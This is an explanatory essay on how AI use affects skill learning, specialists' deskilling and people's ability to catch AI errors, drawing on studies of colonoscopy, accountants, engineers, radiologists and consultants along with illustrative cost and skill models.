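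How much people learn from an AI's answer depends a good deal on whether the answer shows the skill behind it. Someone reading a well-written letter can see that the sentences are short and the main point comes early, and a support worker can reuse a suggested question in the next chat. But the solution to an equation doesn't show how to find it, and Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for mathematics or programming. The marketer's chart is more like the equation's solution, because it leaves out the analyst's reasons for comparing one group of customers with another. An AI can explain those reasons if the marketer asks.

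The feedback people got also differed. Programmers without AI saw an error message when they misunderstood Trio, and customers got annoyed when a support worker's reply didn't work. Students who took an answer from the chatbot had a finished problem whether or not they understood it, which may be why they thought they had learned more than they had. The programmers seem to have judged their own learning more accurately. Those with AI reported learning less, and some said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the details.

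Wanting the skill probably matters, but the evidence is limited. More than 90% of the people in the writing experiments said they were at least somewhat motivated to improve, and the support workers would face similar customers the next day. The programmers, by contrast, would probably never need Trio again. But the students had an exam coming and still used the chatbot as a crutch. In the writing experiments, motivated people gained no more from AI than others did, although there were few unmotivated people to compare them with. In Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, a quarter to a third of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so people may turn to AI when it is easily available even if they want to learn or have been told not to use it.

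The studies also tested different things. The support workers and letter writers did the same task they had practised, while the programmers had to explain code and find faults in it. Someone can learn to write a decent cover letter from an example without being able to say what is wrong with a bad one. Finding faults is the more relevant skill for checking AI's work, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind on it. But the difference in tests can't be the whole explanation, because the students did worse even though their exam tested what they had practised.

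*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover many people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale. Nobody yet knows how much a marketer learns about data analysis from a year of doing it with an AI agent.

### What an outsider has reason to learn

The programmers and students who used AI learned less than people who did the same task without it. Without AI, the marketer usually asked the analyst to do the work, and learned little data analysis that way either, apart from what came up in conversation. An outsider who uses AI may therefore know as much as before, or slightly more, but someone who never learned data analysis is now doing the analyst's work.

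Not learning can be a reasonable choice. In the earlier example, the marketer had a 15% chance of making a serious $1,000 error with AI and the analyst had a 5% chance. If the marketer learned enough to match the analyst, that would save an expected 0.10 × $1,000 = $100 per analysis. Suppose, optimistically, that this takes 100 hours of study at $50 an hour. The marketer would recover the $5,000 after 50 analyses, which takes about a year at one a week and more than 12 years at four a year. If AI improves until the error rates are 3% and 1%, the saving drops to $20 and the marketer needs 250 analyses, so better AI makes not learning more reasonable.

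The marketer may also underestimate the saving. At a 15% error rate, about three of 20 analyses would contain a serious error, but a marketer who can't recognise a skewed comparison may believe that all 20 were fine. People also tend to take on such work one task at a time. No single analysis justifies 100 hours of study, so a marketer who decides afresh each time will never start studying, even if they end up doing 200 analyses.

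Pressure at work also encourages people to rely on AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats effort as a choice that depends partly on how useful AI seems to workers and that affects their later skill. In Smith Business Insight's *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good* (2026), the economist Christopher Cotton compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If employers reward output, even a worker who would prefer to understand the material has to use AI heavily or fall behind less capable colleagues who do. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well this way as "borrowing skills from the AI".

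Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often handed over the task, pasted in the result and checked only its surface. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task, so a marketer who needs a chart by Friday has a reason to work like the novices. Twenty people are too few to show how common these patterns are.

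By the fiftieth chart, the marketer will know what a finished analysis looks like and will probably write better requests. The marketer may also have learned to check the customer total, after a wrong one caused embarrassment in a meeting. But if no one has asked who received the emails, the marketer has had no chance to learn why that matters, and will accept the next skewed comparison as readily as the first.

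## How specialists lose skill when AI does their tasks

When a marketer uses AI for analyses that used to go to an analyst, the analyst gets less practice and may slowly get worse at the work that remains. The marketer doesn't lose this skill because they never had it.

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem among people who run industrial processes from a control room. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something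 unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running, so automating the easy parts of the job can make the remaining work more difficult.

The same could happen to the analyst. If AI does all the easy counting, the analyst may face a hard question, such as what effect the discount email had, without having looked at the shop's data for months.

The paradox of supervision is the modern version of Bainbridge's argument. Anthropic (2025) uses the phrase in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study of its own staff. One employee worried more about becoming unable to use AI safely than about becoming unable to work without it.

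Supervising an AI agent is harder than supervising a factory in one way. An alarm often alerts a factory operator to a fault, but an analyst gets no warning when an agent compares the wrong groups of customers. The analyst therefore needs skill to notice the fault as well as to fix it.

### How far skill could fall

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what losing practice could do:

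*next period's skill = (1 − d) × current skill + g × hands-on practice*

Here *d* is the share of skill a person forgets each period, and *g* is how much skill a unit of practice adds. Skill levels off at *g × practice / d*, where learning and forgetting balance.

Suppose the analyst loses 10% of their skill each quarter and gains 10 points from a full quarter of practice. Their skill then settles at 10 / 0.10 = 100 points. If they delegate half of the practice to AI, they gain only 5 points a quarter, and their skill eventually settles at 50. The table compares this analyst with two newcomers who start from zero.

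| Time | Expert who delegates half | Newcomer with full practice | Newcomer who delegates half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 83 | 34 | 17 |
| 2 years | 72 | 57 | 28 |
| 5 years | 56 | 88 | 44 |
| Eventually | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The expert loses only 5 points in the first quarter, which would be hard to notice in a job where every analysis is different. In the long run, the expert's skill falls to the level of the newcomer who delegates half the work and never becomes good at the job.

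In the model, every hour of practice is equally useful, which is rarely true. Skill would settle at 80 if the delegated half was routine and supplied only a fifth of the learning, but at 20 if it supplied four-fifths. Checking the AI's work may also count as practice. If an hour of checking teaches 40% as much as an hour of analysis, an analyst who delegates half the work and checks all of it settles at 70. An analyst who spends the saved time on harder problems could end up above 100.

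### Doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known measurement of skill loss among specialists using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

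The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the AI system was introduced with the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). This percentage, called the adenoma detection rate, doesn't measure what share of existing adenomas doctors find, so it also falls if fewer patients have adenomas.

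The study was observational. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result.

The change in workload is harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the second possibility.

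The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates. At one, the rate dropped from 39.7% to about 28%. Some of the fall at these centres may be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on. That is below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate after the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the earlier trials also did worse than usual without AI, so those trials exaggerated its benefit.

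Loss of practice cannot easily explain the result either. The doctors still did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than before. In the model above, an 18% cut in practice would lower skill from 100 to about 98 after one quarter, whereas the adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth. If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how attentively the doctors looked. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Doctors might break such a habit much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

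*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,013 colonoscopies from a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
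|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The trial found no deskilling, since the only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI. But it cannot rule out a fairly large loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall to about 23%, nearly as big as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss of skill.

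Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI on other days, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study is evidence against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Three years of extra experience could also, again, have made up for a loss of skill.

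The adenoma rate may not measure the skill that matters most. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that doctors would hardly have needed AI to see these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed.

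In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a reason for further research, not as an established effect. That seems right, since two later studies with more colonoscopies did not find the same fall. There is much stronger evidence that physicians worry about losing skills than that they actually lose them. In a 2026 survey described by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

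AI-assisted colonoscopy is also a mild case of offloading, because the doctor still steers the camera, watches the screen and removes the growths. An analyst has much less left to do when an AI agent returns a finished chart.

### Accountants who lost their software

The accountants mentioned earlier, who could not carry out a process after their company replaced its software, had handed much more of the task to software. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied how the accountants came to depend on it. The software handled fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. It tracked how they lost value and produced tax and financial reports. The accountants found this work complex and tedious, and had left it to the software for more than a decade.

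After the change, the accountants had to prepare the reports themselves, and a client found errors in them. Rinta-Kahila says in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accountants knew too little to correct the errors, so the company had to pay the software's supplier to do it. The accountants then had to relearn the work.

While the old software was running, the workers had stopped following what it did, and they no longer checked its reports or kept up with the relevant tax law. The software almost never made mistakes, so this caused no trouble at the time. But as they understood less, they could check less of its work and had to rely on it more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this a vicious circle and argue that workers and managers may both fail to notice it.

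The simple model predicts a much larger loss if the analyst practices less as skill falls. The analyst who delegated half of the work settled at 50 because the amount of practice stayed the same. Suppose instead that the analyst does half of the work by hand at first, and that this share shrinks in proportion to skill. Skill then drops by 5% every quarter and keeps falling toward zero. It reaches 36 after five years and 13 after ten, compared with 56 and 51 when practice stays at half.

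This case comes from one company, so it is evidence that skill can disappear in this way but not that it often does. The software also followed fixed rules rather than using AI. Someone whose AI makes a mistake every week has more reason to stay alert than the accountants had. But as AI becomes more reliable, its users' situation will become more like the accountants'.

The accounting manager still thought the software had been highly beneficial, and blamed the trouble on complacency. That may be a fair judgement, since the software saved the company tedious work for more than a decade and the trouble was limited to one difficult changeover.

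### Engineers who use their own company's AI

Anthropic studied employees who delegate to AI agents every day. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Many engineers had begun to work outside their speciality. Back-end engineers were now building user interfaces, and one had made a complex interface with Claude that surprised the company's designers.

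Some also described what they no longer practised. An engineer fixing a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer skips that reading. Another employee worried about no longer solving an easy version of a task before struggling with a harder one, which is close to Bainbridge's point about the easy parts.

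Employees often asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together.

The respondents to Anthropic's staff survey were partly self-selected. Anthropic advertised the survey in staff channels and messaged 207 people directly, of whom 31% responded. It then interviewed the first 53 people to volunteer. Employees with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic makes Claude, so employees may have played down their complaints.

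Anthropic's study shows what engineers had noticed and what they feared, but not how much skill they had lost, because it did not test their skills. Some engineers thought they were learning faster than before.

The best models available to the staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed. Between February and August 2025 alone, the average longest run of actions that the company's coding agent took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Engineers who use current agents probably get less hands-on practice than those in the study.

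Recruiters describe a similar loss in *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), which is based on interviews with 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025. They believed that they made the final decisions, but AI often wrote the job requirements, the criteria for judging interviews and the summaries of what candidates had said. The paper reports signs of deskilling, particularly among junior recruiters. A recruiter who no longer works out what a job requires has little to compare the AI's summary with. These are again people's own accounts, and the study included only recruiters who used AI.

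### How cross-role work reduces practice

A specialist can lose practice when colleagues start using AI, even if the specialist refuses to use it. If a marketer asks an AI agent about a discount email instead of asking an analyst, the analyst never sees the question.

Specialists will probably stop receiving the easy questions first, because outsiders can get convincing answers to them from AI. Easy analyses teach an expert little about methods, but they show what ordinary results look like. An analyst who sees 50 ordinary email campaigns a year, most of which change customers' behaviour by a percent or two, will immediately doubt a 30% effect. If marketers analyse the ordinary campaigns themselves and bring only the strange ones to the analyst, the analyst may lose this sense of what is normal.

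Junior analysts have more to lose because they usually start with the easy questions. If they still get this work but do it with AI, they may learn less from it, as programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did when they used AI to work with an unfamiliar tool. Senior analysts also lose conversations in which a colleague's simple question reveals a bigger problem. For example, the marketer might have mentioned the mailing list while asking for a chart.

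Freelancers may already be losing routine work to AI. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that clients increasingly do this work with AI, then hire freelancers to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Many translators went through the same change when machine translation improved, and now revise machine drafts instead of translating from scratch. A content writer who spends the day correcting an AI's mistakes gets less practice at writing, although finding mistakes in fluent text can take considerable skill. Rajpal's position paper draws on an unfinished interview study, so it does not show how common this change is among freelancers.

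Analysts who no longer get easy questions may have more time for difficult ones, as in Garicano's hierarchy, and learn more from those. They lose skill if the freed time goes to meetings, or if so few questions reach them that the company cuts their hours. They may also review more of their colleagues' work, which gives them a different kind of practice.

Specialists can also lose practice by taking on other people's work. Suppose an analyst who works 40 hours a week starts spending 10 of them writing campaigns and building web pages with AI. If AI also takes over a third of the remaining 30 hours of analysis, only 20 hours of practice remain. In the simple model, skill settles at 50. Neither change looks drastic by itself, since the new work alone would have left skill at 75, and handing a third of the analysis to AI would have left it at 67.

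If AI does most of the work on the web pages, the analyst may learn little about building them in those 10 hours. The analyst could then produce a wider range of work than before while getting worse at analysis and not becoming good at anything else.

Specialists with AI do not always range more widely, however, as the two-year study of code completion mentioned earlier found.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

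Some specialists reply that the skills they are losing no longer matter. One Anthropic engineer objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it implies that programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. Programmers have lost skills before. Early programmers often wrote in assembly language, where they had to spell out each step for the processor. Later languages automated those steps, and most programmers now know much less than their predecessors did about how a computer handles memory.

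Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that people can safely lose skills that technology has made obsolete, such as changing gears by hand when the car has an automatic gearbox. Maintaining those skills would take time away from more useful ones. The harm comes when workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand.

Most programmers don't need to know assembly language because compilers, the programs that translate their code for the processor, get exact instructions and very rarely make mistakes in following them. Programmers can also test the finished program without reading the assembly code, and a few specialists still know enough to repair a compiler when it fails.

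An AI agent usually gets a much vaguer request. When the marketer asks whether the discount email worked, the agent has to decide which customers to compare, and running the analysis again won't reveal a bad choice. The analyst can probably forget how to write the code that joins two tables without much harm, since an error there often produces an odd total. But the skill of choosing a fair comparison is worth keeping as long as agents sometimes choose badly.

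How long it remains worthwhile for analysts to stay in practice depends on how often the AI makes serious errors. In an invented example, a company runs 500 AI analyses a year, 10% of them have a serious error, and each error that nobody catches costs $1,000. An analyst in practice catches 60% of the errors, while one out of practice catches 20%. Staying in practice therefore prevents 20 costly errors a year and saves $20,000. If it takes 100 hours a year at $50 an hour, it costs $5,000 and is clearly worth it. If the AI improves until only 1% of analyses have a serious error, staying in practice saves only $2,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

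By that calculation, the accountants may have been right to let their skill decline while the software was almost flawless. The calculation leaves out the chance that the company will replace the tool, or use it for a new kind of problem on which it fails more often. Another Anthropic engineer admitted to losing skills but said they could come back if needed. They might not come back in time. In the simple model, an analyst whose skill has fallen to 50 reaches only 67 after a year of full practice. Real recovery may be quicker, because people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but the accountants' client found the errors before the accountants started relearning.

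## How well people catch AI errors outside their field

A client noticed the accountants' mistakes. When a marketer presents a skewed comparison at a meeting, nobody else there may be able to spot the problem, so the marketer has to catch it beforehand. People who worry about cross-role work assume that outsiders catch fewer errors than specialists. That is plausible, but few studies test it directly. The clearest ones come from medicine, where the outsiders are usually other doctors or students. There is more evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI even in their own field.

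### Four steps in catching an error

To catch an error, a reviewer has to know what a right answer would look like, suspect that the AI's answer is wrong, test that suspicion, and then reject the answer or take it to someone who knows more. The table shows these steps for the two faults in the discount email analysis and for a broken sign-up form that the marketer asked an AI agent to repair.

| Step | Double-counted customers | Skewed comparison | Broken sign-up form |
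|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is right | The shop has about 40,000 customers | The two groups should have been alike before the email | A new sign-up should arrive |
| Suspect a fault | 61,000 is too high | No number looks odd | The form still fails |
| Test it | Look up the customer list | See how the groups behaved earlier | Fill in the form |
| Reject or escalate | Ask the agent to recount | Drop the conclusion or ask an analyst | Ask for another repair |

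The marketer fails at the first two steps of the skewed comparison. Suppose 7% of the customers who got the discount email left within three months, compared with 10% of the others. The agent's figure of 30% comes from this difference. An analyst who knew that the email went only to people who had opened an earlier one could check the previous quarter, when nobody got a discount. If 7.2% of the people who opened emails left in that quarter and 10% of the rest did, almost the whole difference existed before the discount, which reduced departures by only about 3%.

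The marketer could have the agent run the same test in minutes, but has no reason to ask because 30% looks like a good result. AI has made testing much quicker, but it may also have made people less likely to suspect a fault. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially among novices. Someone who pastes in the AI's text unread, as some technologists at IG Group may have done, skips all four steps.

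People who know nothing about code can test the sign-up form, because they can see its result. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who checked an AI-written web application by running it and watching what it did. A nurse in the same survey checked an AI-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. But running an application tests only what the tester thinks to try, so it can miss a leak like the one in the earlier booking-page example.

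Small weaknesses at each step add up. A reviewer who succeeds at each of the four steps 95% of the time catches 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of errors. At 80% per step, the reviewer catches only about 41%. A single weak step can lower the total just as much. A reviewer who succeeds 95% of the time at three steps but only 47% of the time at the fourth catches about 40% of errors. The success rates in these examples are invented.

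### Specialists and outsiders on the same errors

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to comparing how well people catch AI errors inside and outside their field. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers labelled some as AI-generated.

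| Cases with a wrong suggestion | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Got both right | 28% | 17% |
| Got one right | 44% | 41% |
| Got neither right | 28% | 42% |
| Implied detection rate | 50% | 38% |

The last row can be calculated from the others because each doctor saw two wrong suggestions. Catching an error here means giving the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion. The radiologists did better but still missed about half of the errors.

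The radiologists' advantage seems to come from reading X-rays better, since wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Compared with right advice, it lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and about 38 for the other doctors. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were about as accurate with it as when they thought it came from a colleague.

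Doctors were also less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so some may have suspected that the advice was wrong and followed it anyway. In a hospital they could have asked a colleague, but the experiment gave them no way to.

The other doctors in this study worked in fields close to radiology. A marketer probably knows less about statistics than an emergency doctor knows about X-rays, so the gap between specialists and outsiders in catching AI errors could be wider in typical cross-role work. It could also be narrower, because a radiologist in an online experiment has less reason to look closely than one with a patient waiting.

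Experience made a larger difference in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
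|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told who could check the AI. However, all the participants were radiologists, so the experiment compares people with different levels of experience within the field. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a product a hospital would be likely to keep.

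In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted images alone and then saw an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both among students and across all participants. Incorrect feedback hurt students more, lowering their accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points across all participants. The harm was much smaller than in the mammogram study, perhaps because people had already committed to an answer.

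Specialists can also reject AI answers that are right. An error-detection rate doesn't count these false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every answer would get a perfect score. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first judgement even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong one with the AI's help. A follow-up to the chest X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reports a benefit for doctors outside radiology, but those doctors saw only correct advice.

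Outside medicine, the evidence is more limited. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers judged AI answers to questions in their own fields, and all ten noticed some kind of incorrect answer without being prompted. Five worried that plausible but wrong statements would mislead non-experts. They may well be right, but the study included no non-experts.

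A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant errors in half of a set of 50 AI-written analyses, give the full set to both marketers and analysts, and count the errors each group catches and the sound analyses it rejects. Until someone does this, any estimate of the gap in ordinary office work is a guess.

### Consultants misled in their own field

Knowing their field did not protect management consultants from AI errors in an experiment BCG ran in 2023, a year before the one on data science. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports on 758 consultants doing work close to their ordinary jobs. About half developed a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and those with AI did clearly better work. The other half did a task that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

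In that task, 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had notes from interviews with people at the company and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand, even when it had both.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Time compared with no AI |
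|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and training in prompting | 60% | 30% less |

If GPT-4 helped nobody who would otherwise have been wrong, it misled about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right in the group without training, and nearly three in ten in the group with training. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't protect people. It consisted of videos and documents on using the tool effectively, which is a different skill from judging whether to believe its answers.

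Wrong answers written with AI also read well. Other consultants and business students graded how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 out of 10 when written without AI and roughly 7 when written with it. Correct ones written without AI averaged 6. A manager who judges reports by the quality of the argument could therefore prefer a wrong recommendation written with AI to a correct one written without it.

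The experiment had only one task of this kind, and newer models would probably detect the clue in the interviews, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants today. The participants were also early in their careers. Consultants with a year or less at BCG were 12 percentage points less likely to be right than the rest, after the researchers adjusted for other differences, so senior consultants might have done better. But every participant had the relevant training, a financial incentive to do well and the option of ignoring the AI. If they accepted a plausible wrong answer, a marketer working on a statistical question probably would too.

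### Why people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same habit with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

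In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with a chatbot consulted it about half the time. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when its answers were right and 32% when its answers were wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

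The 80% figure overstates the harm from the bad advice. More than half of people's answers without a chatbot were also wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, and those who consulted the chatbot may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this habit "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. People were more likely to follow bad advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a reasoning test.

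People who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot did not always find the right one. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, replaced it with the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. The last figure rose to 14% with a 30-second limit. The marketer who realises that 30% is too high may likewise not know the true effect.

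In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. People can therefore check more carefully than they usually do. But the researchers changed the payment and the feedback together, so the feedback may explain most of the improvement, and few jobs provide feedback so quickly. Wharton Executive Education (2026) recommends the findings to anyone who manages people, but solving a puzzle for 20 cents differs from writing a report under one's own name.

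Workers' own accounts suggest that confidence affects how much they check. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Other things equal, the odds that someone reported critical thinking halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI. The odds rose by about 30% with each point of confidence in doing the task and by about 36% with each point of confidence in evaluating the output. Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%.

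This is a concern for people working outside their field if they trust themselves less and the AI more than a specialist would. The survey doesn't show that they do, and confident people aren't necessarily skilled. It also measured whether people thought they had been critical, not whether they had caught any errors. Some may have trusted the AI because the task was easy, in which case it was sensible to check less.

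The workers' explanations fit the four steps quite well. Of the 319 workers, 58 described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. One said it was hard to tell whether the AI was right about translations or mathematics. Difficulty improving an answer after noticing its limits came up another 72 times. One worker's colleagues criticised a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but she didn't know how she could have improved it. Some workers knew how to check but didn't have time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the result.

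### Overrating work done with AI

The earlier rule for keeping or handing over a task depends on *p_o*, the outsider's chance of leaving a serious error in the work. People who use AI seem to underestimate this chance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem.

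| Measure | Problems out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Participants' actual score with AI | 13.0 |
| What they thought they had scored | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT's actual score alone | 13.7 |
| What they thought ChatGPT would score alone | 17.7 |

Participants got about 35% of the problems wrong but, like the overconfident marketer in the earlier example, thought their error rate was only half that (17.5%). They overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves, which suggests they judged their own results largely by how good they thought the tool was.

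AI did seem to help. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so other differences may explain some of the gain. AI was probably not the only source of overconfidence, because participants thought they would have scored 11.6 without it, about two points more than the people in the earlier study scored.

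Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. This result, like the one on the consultants' training in prompting, suggests that knowing about AI is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 but guessed 15.3, while the best group scored 16 and guessed 17.7. Self-ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find the people whose work most needed checking.

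Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 people in total. Participants overestimated their performance even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Most rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and they often copied in the question and accepted the answer. A person who does this learns nothing about how hard the problem was.

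People can work with AI without overestimating their own knowledge. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a later test, and on average they did slightly better than they expected, whether or not they had worked with AI. The size of the misjudgement did not differ significantly between the groups. People were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A marketer could therefore judge their own knowledge of statistics accurately, or even underestimate it, and still overrate a chart that an AI made for them.

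### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get through depends on how much work people do with AI, as well as on the AI and the reviewer:

*undetected errors = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)*

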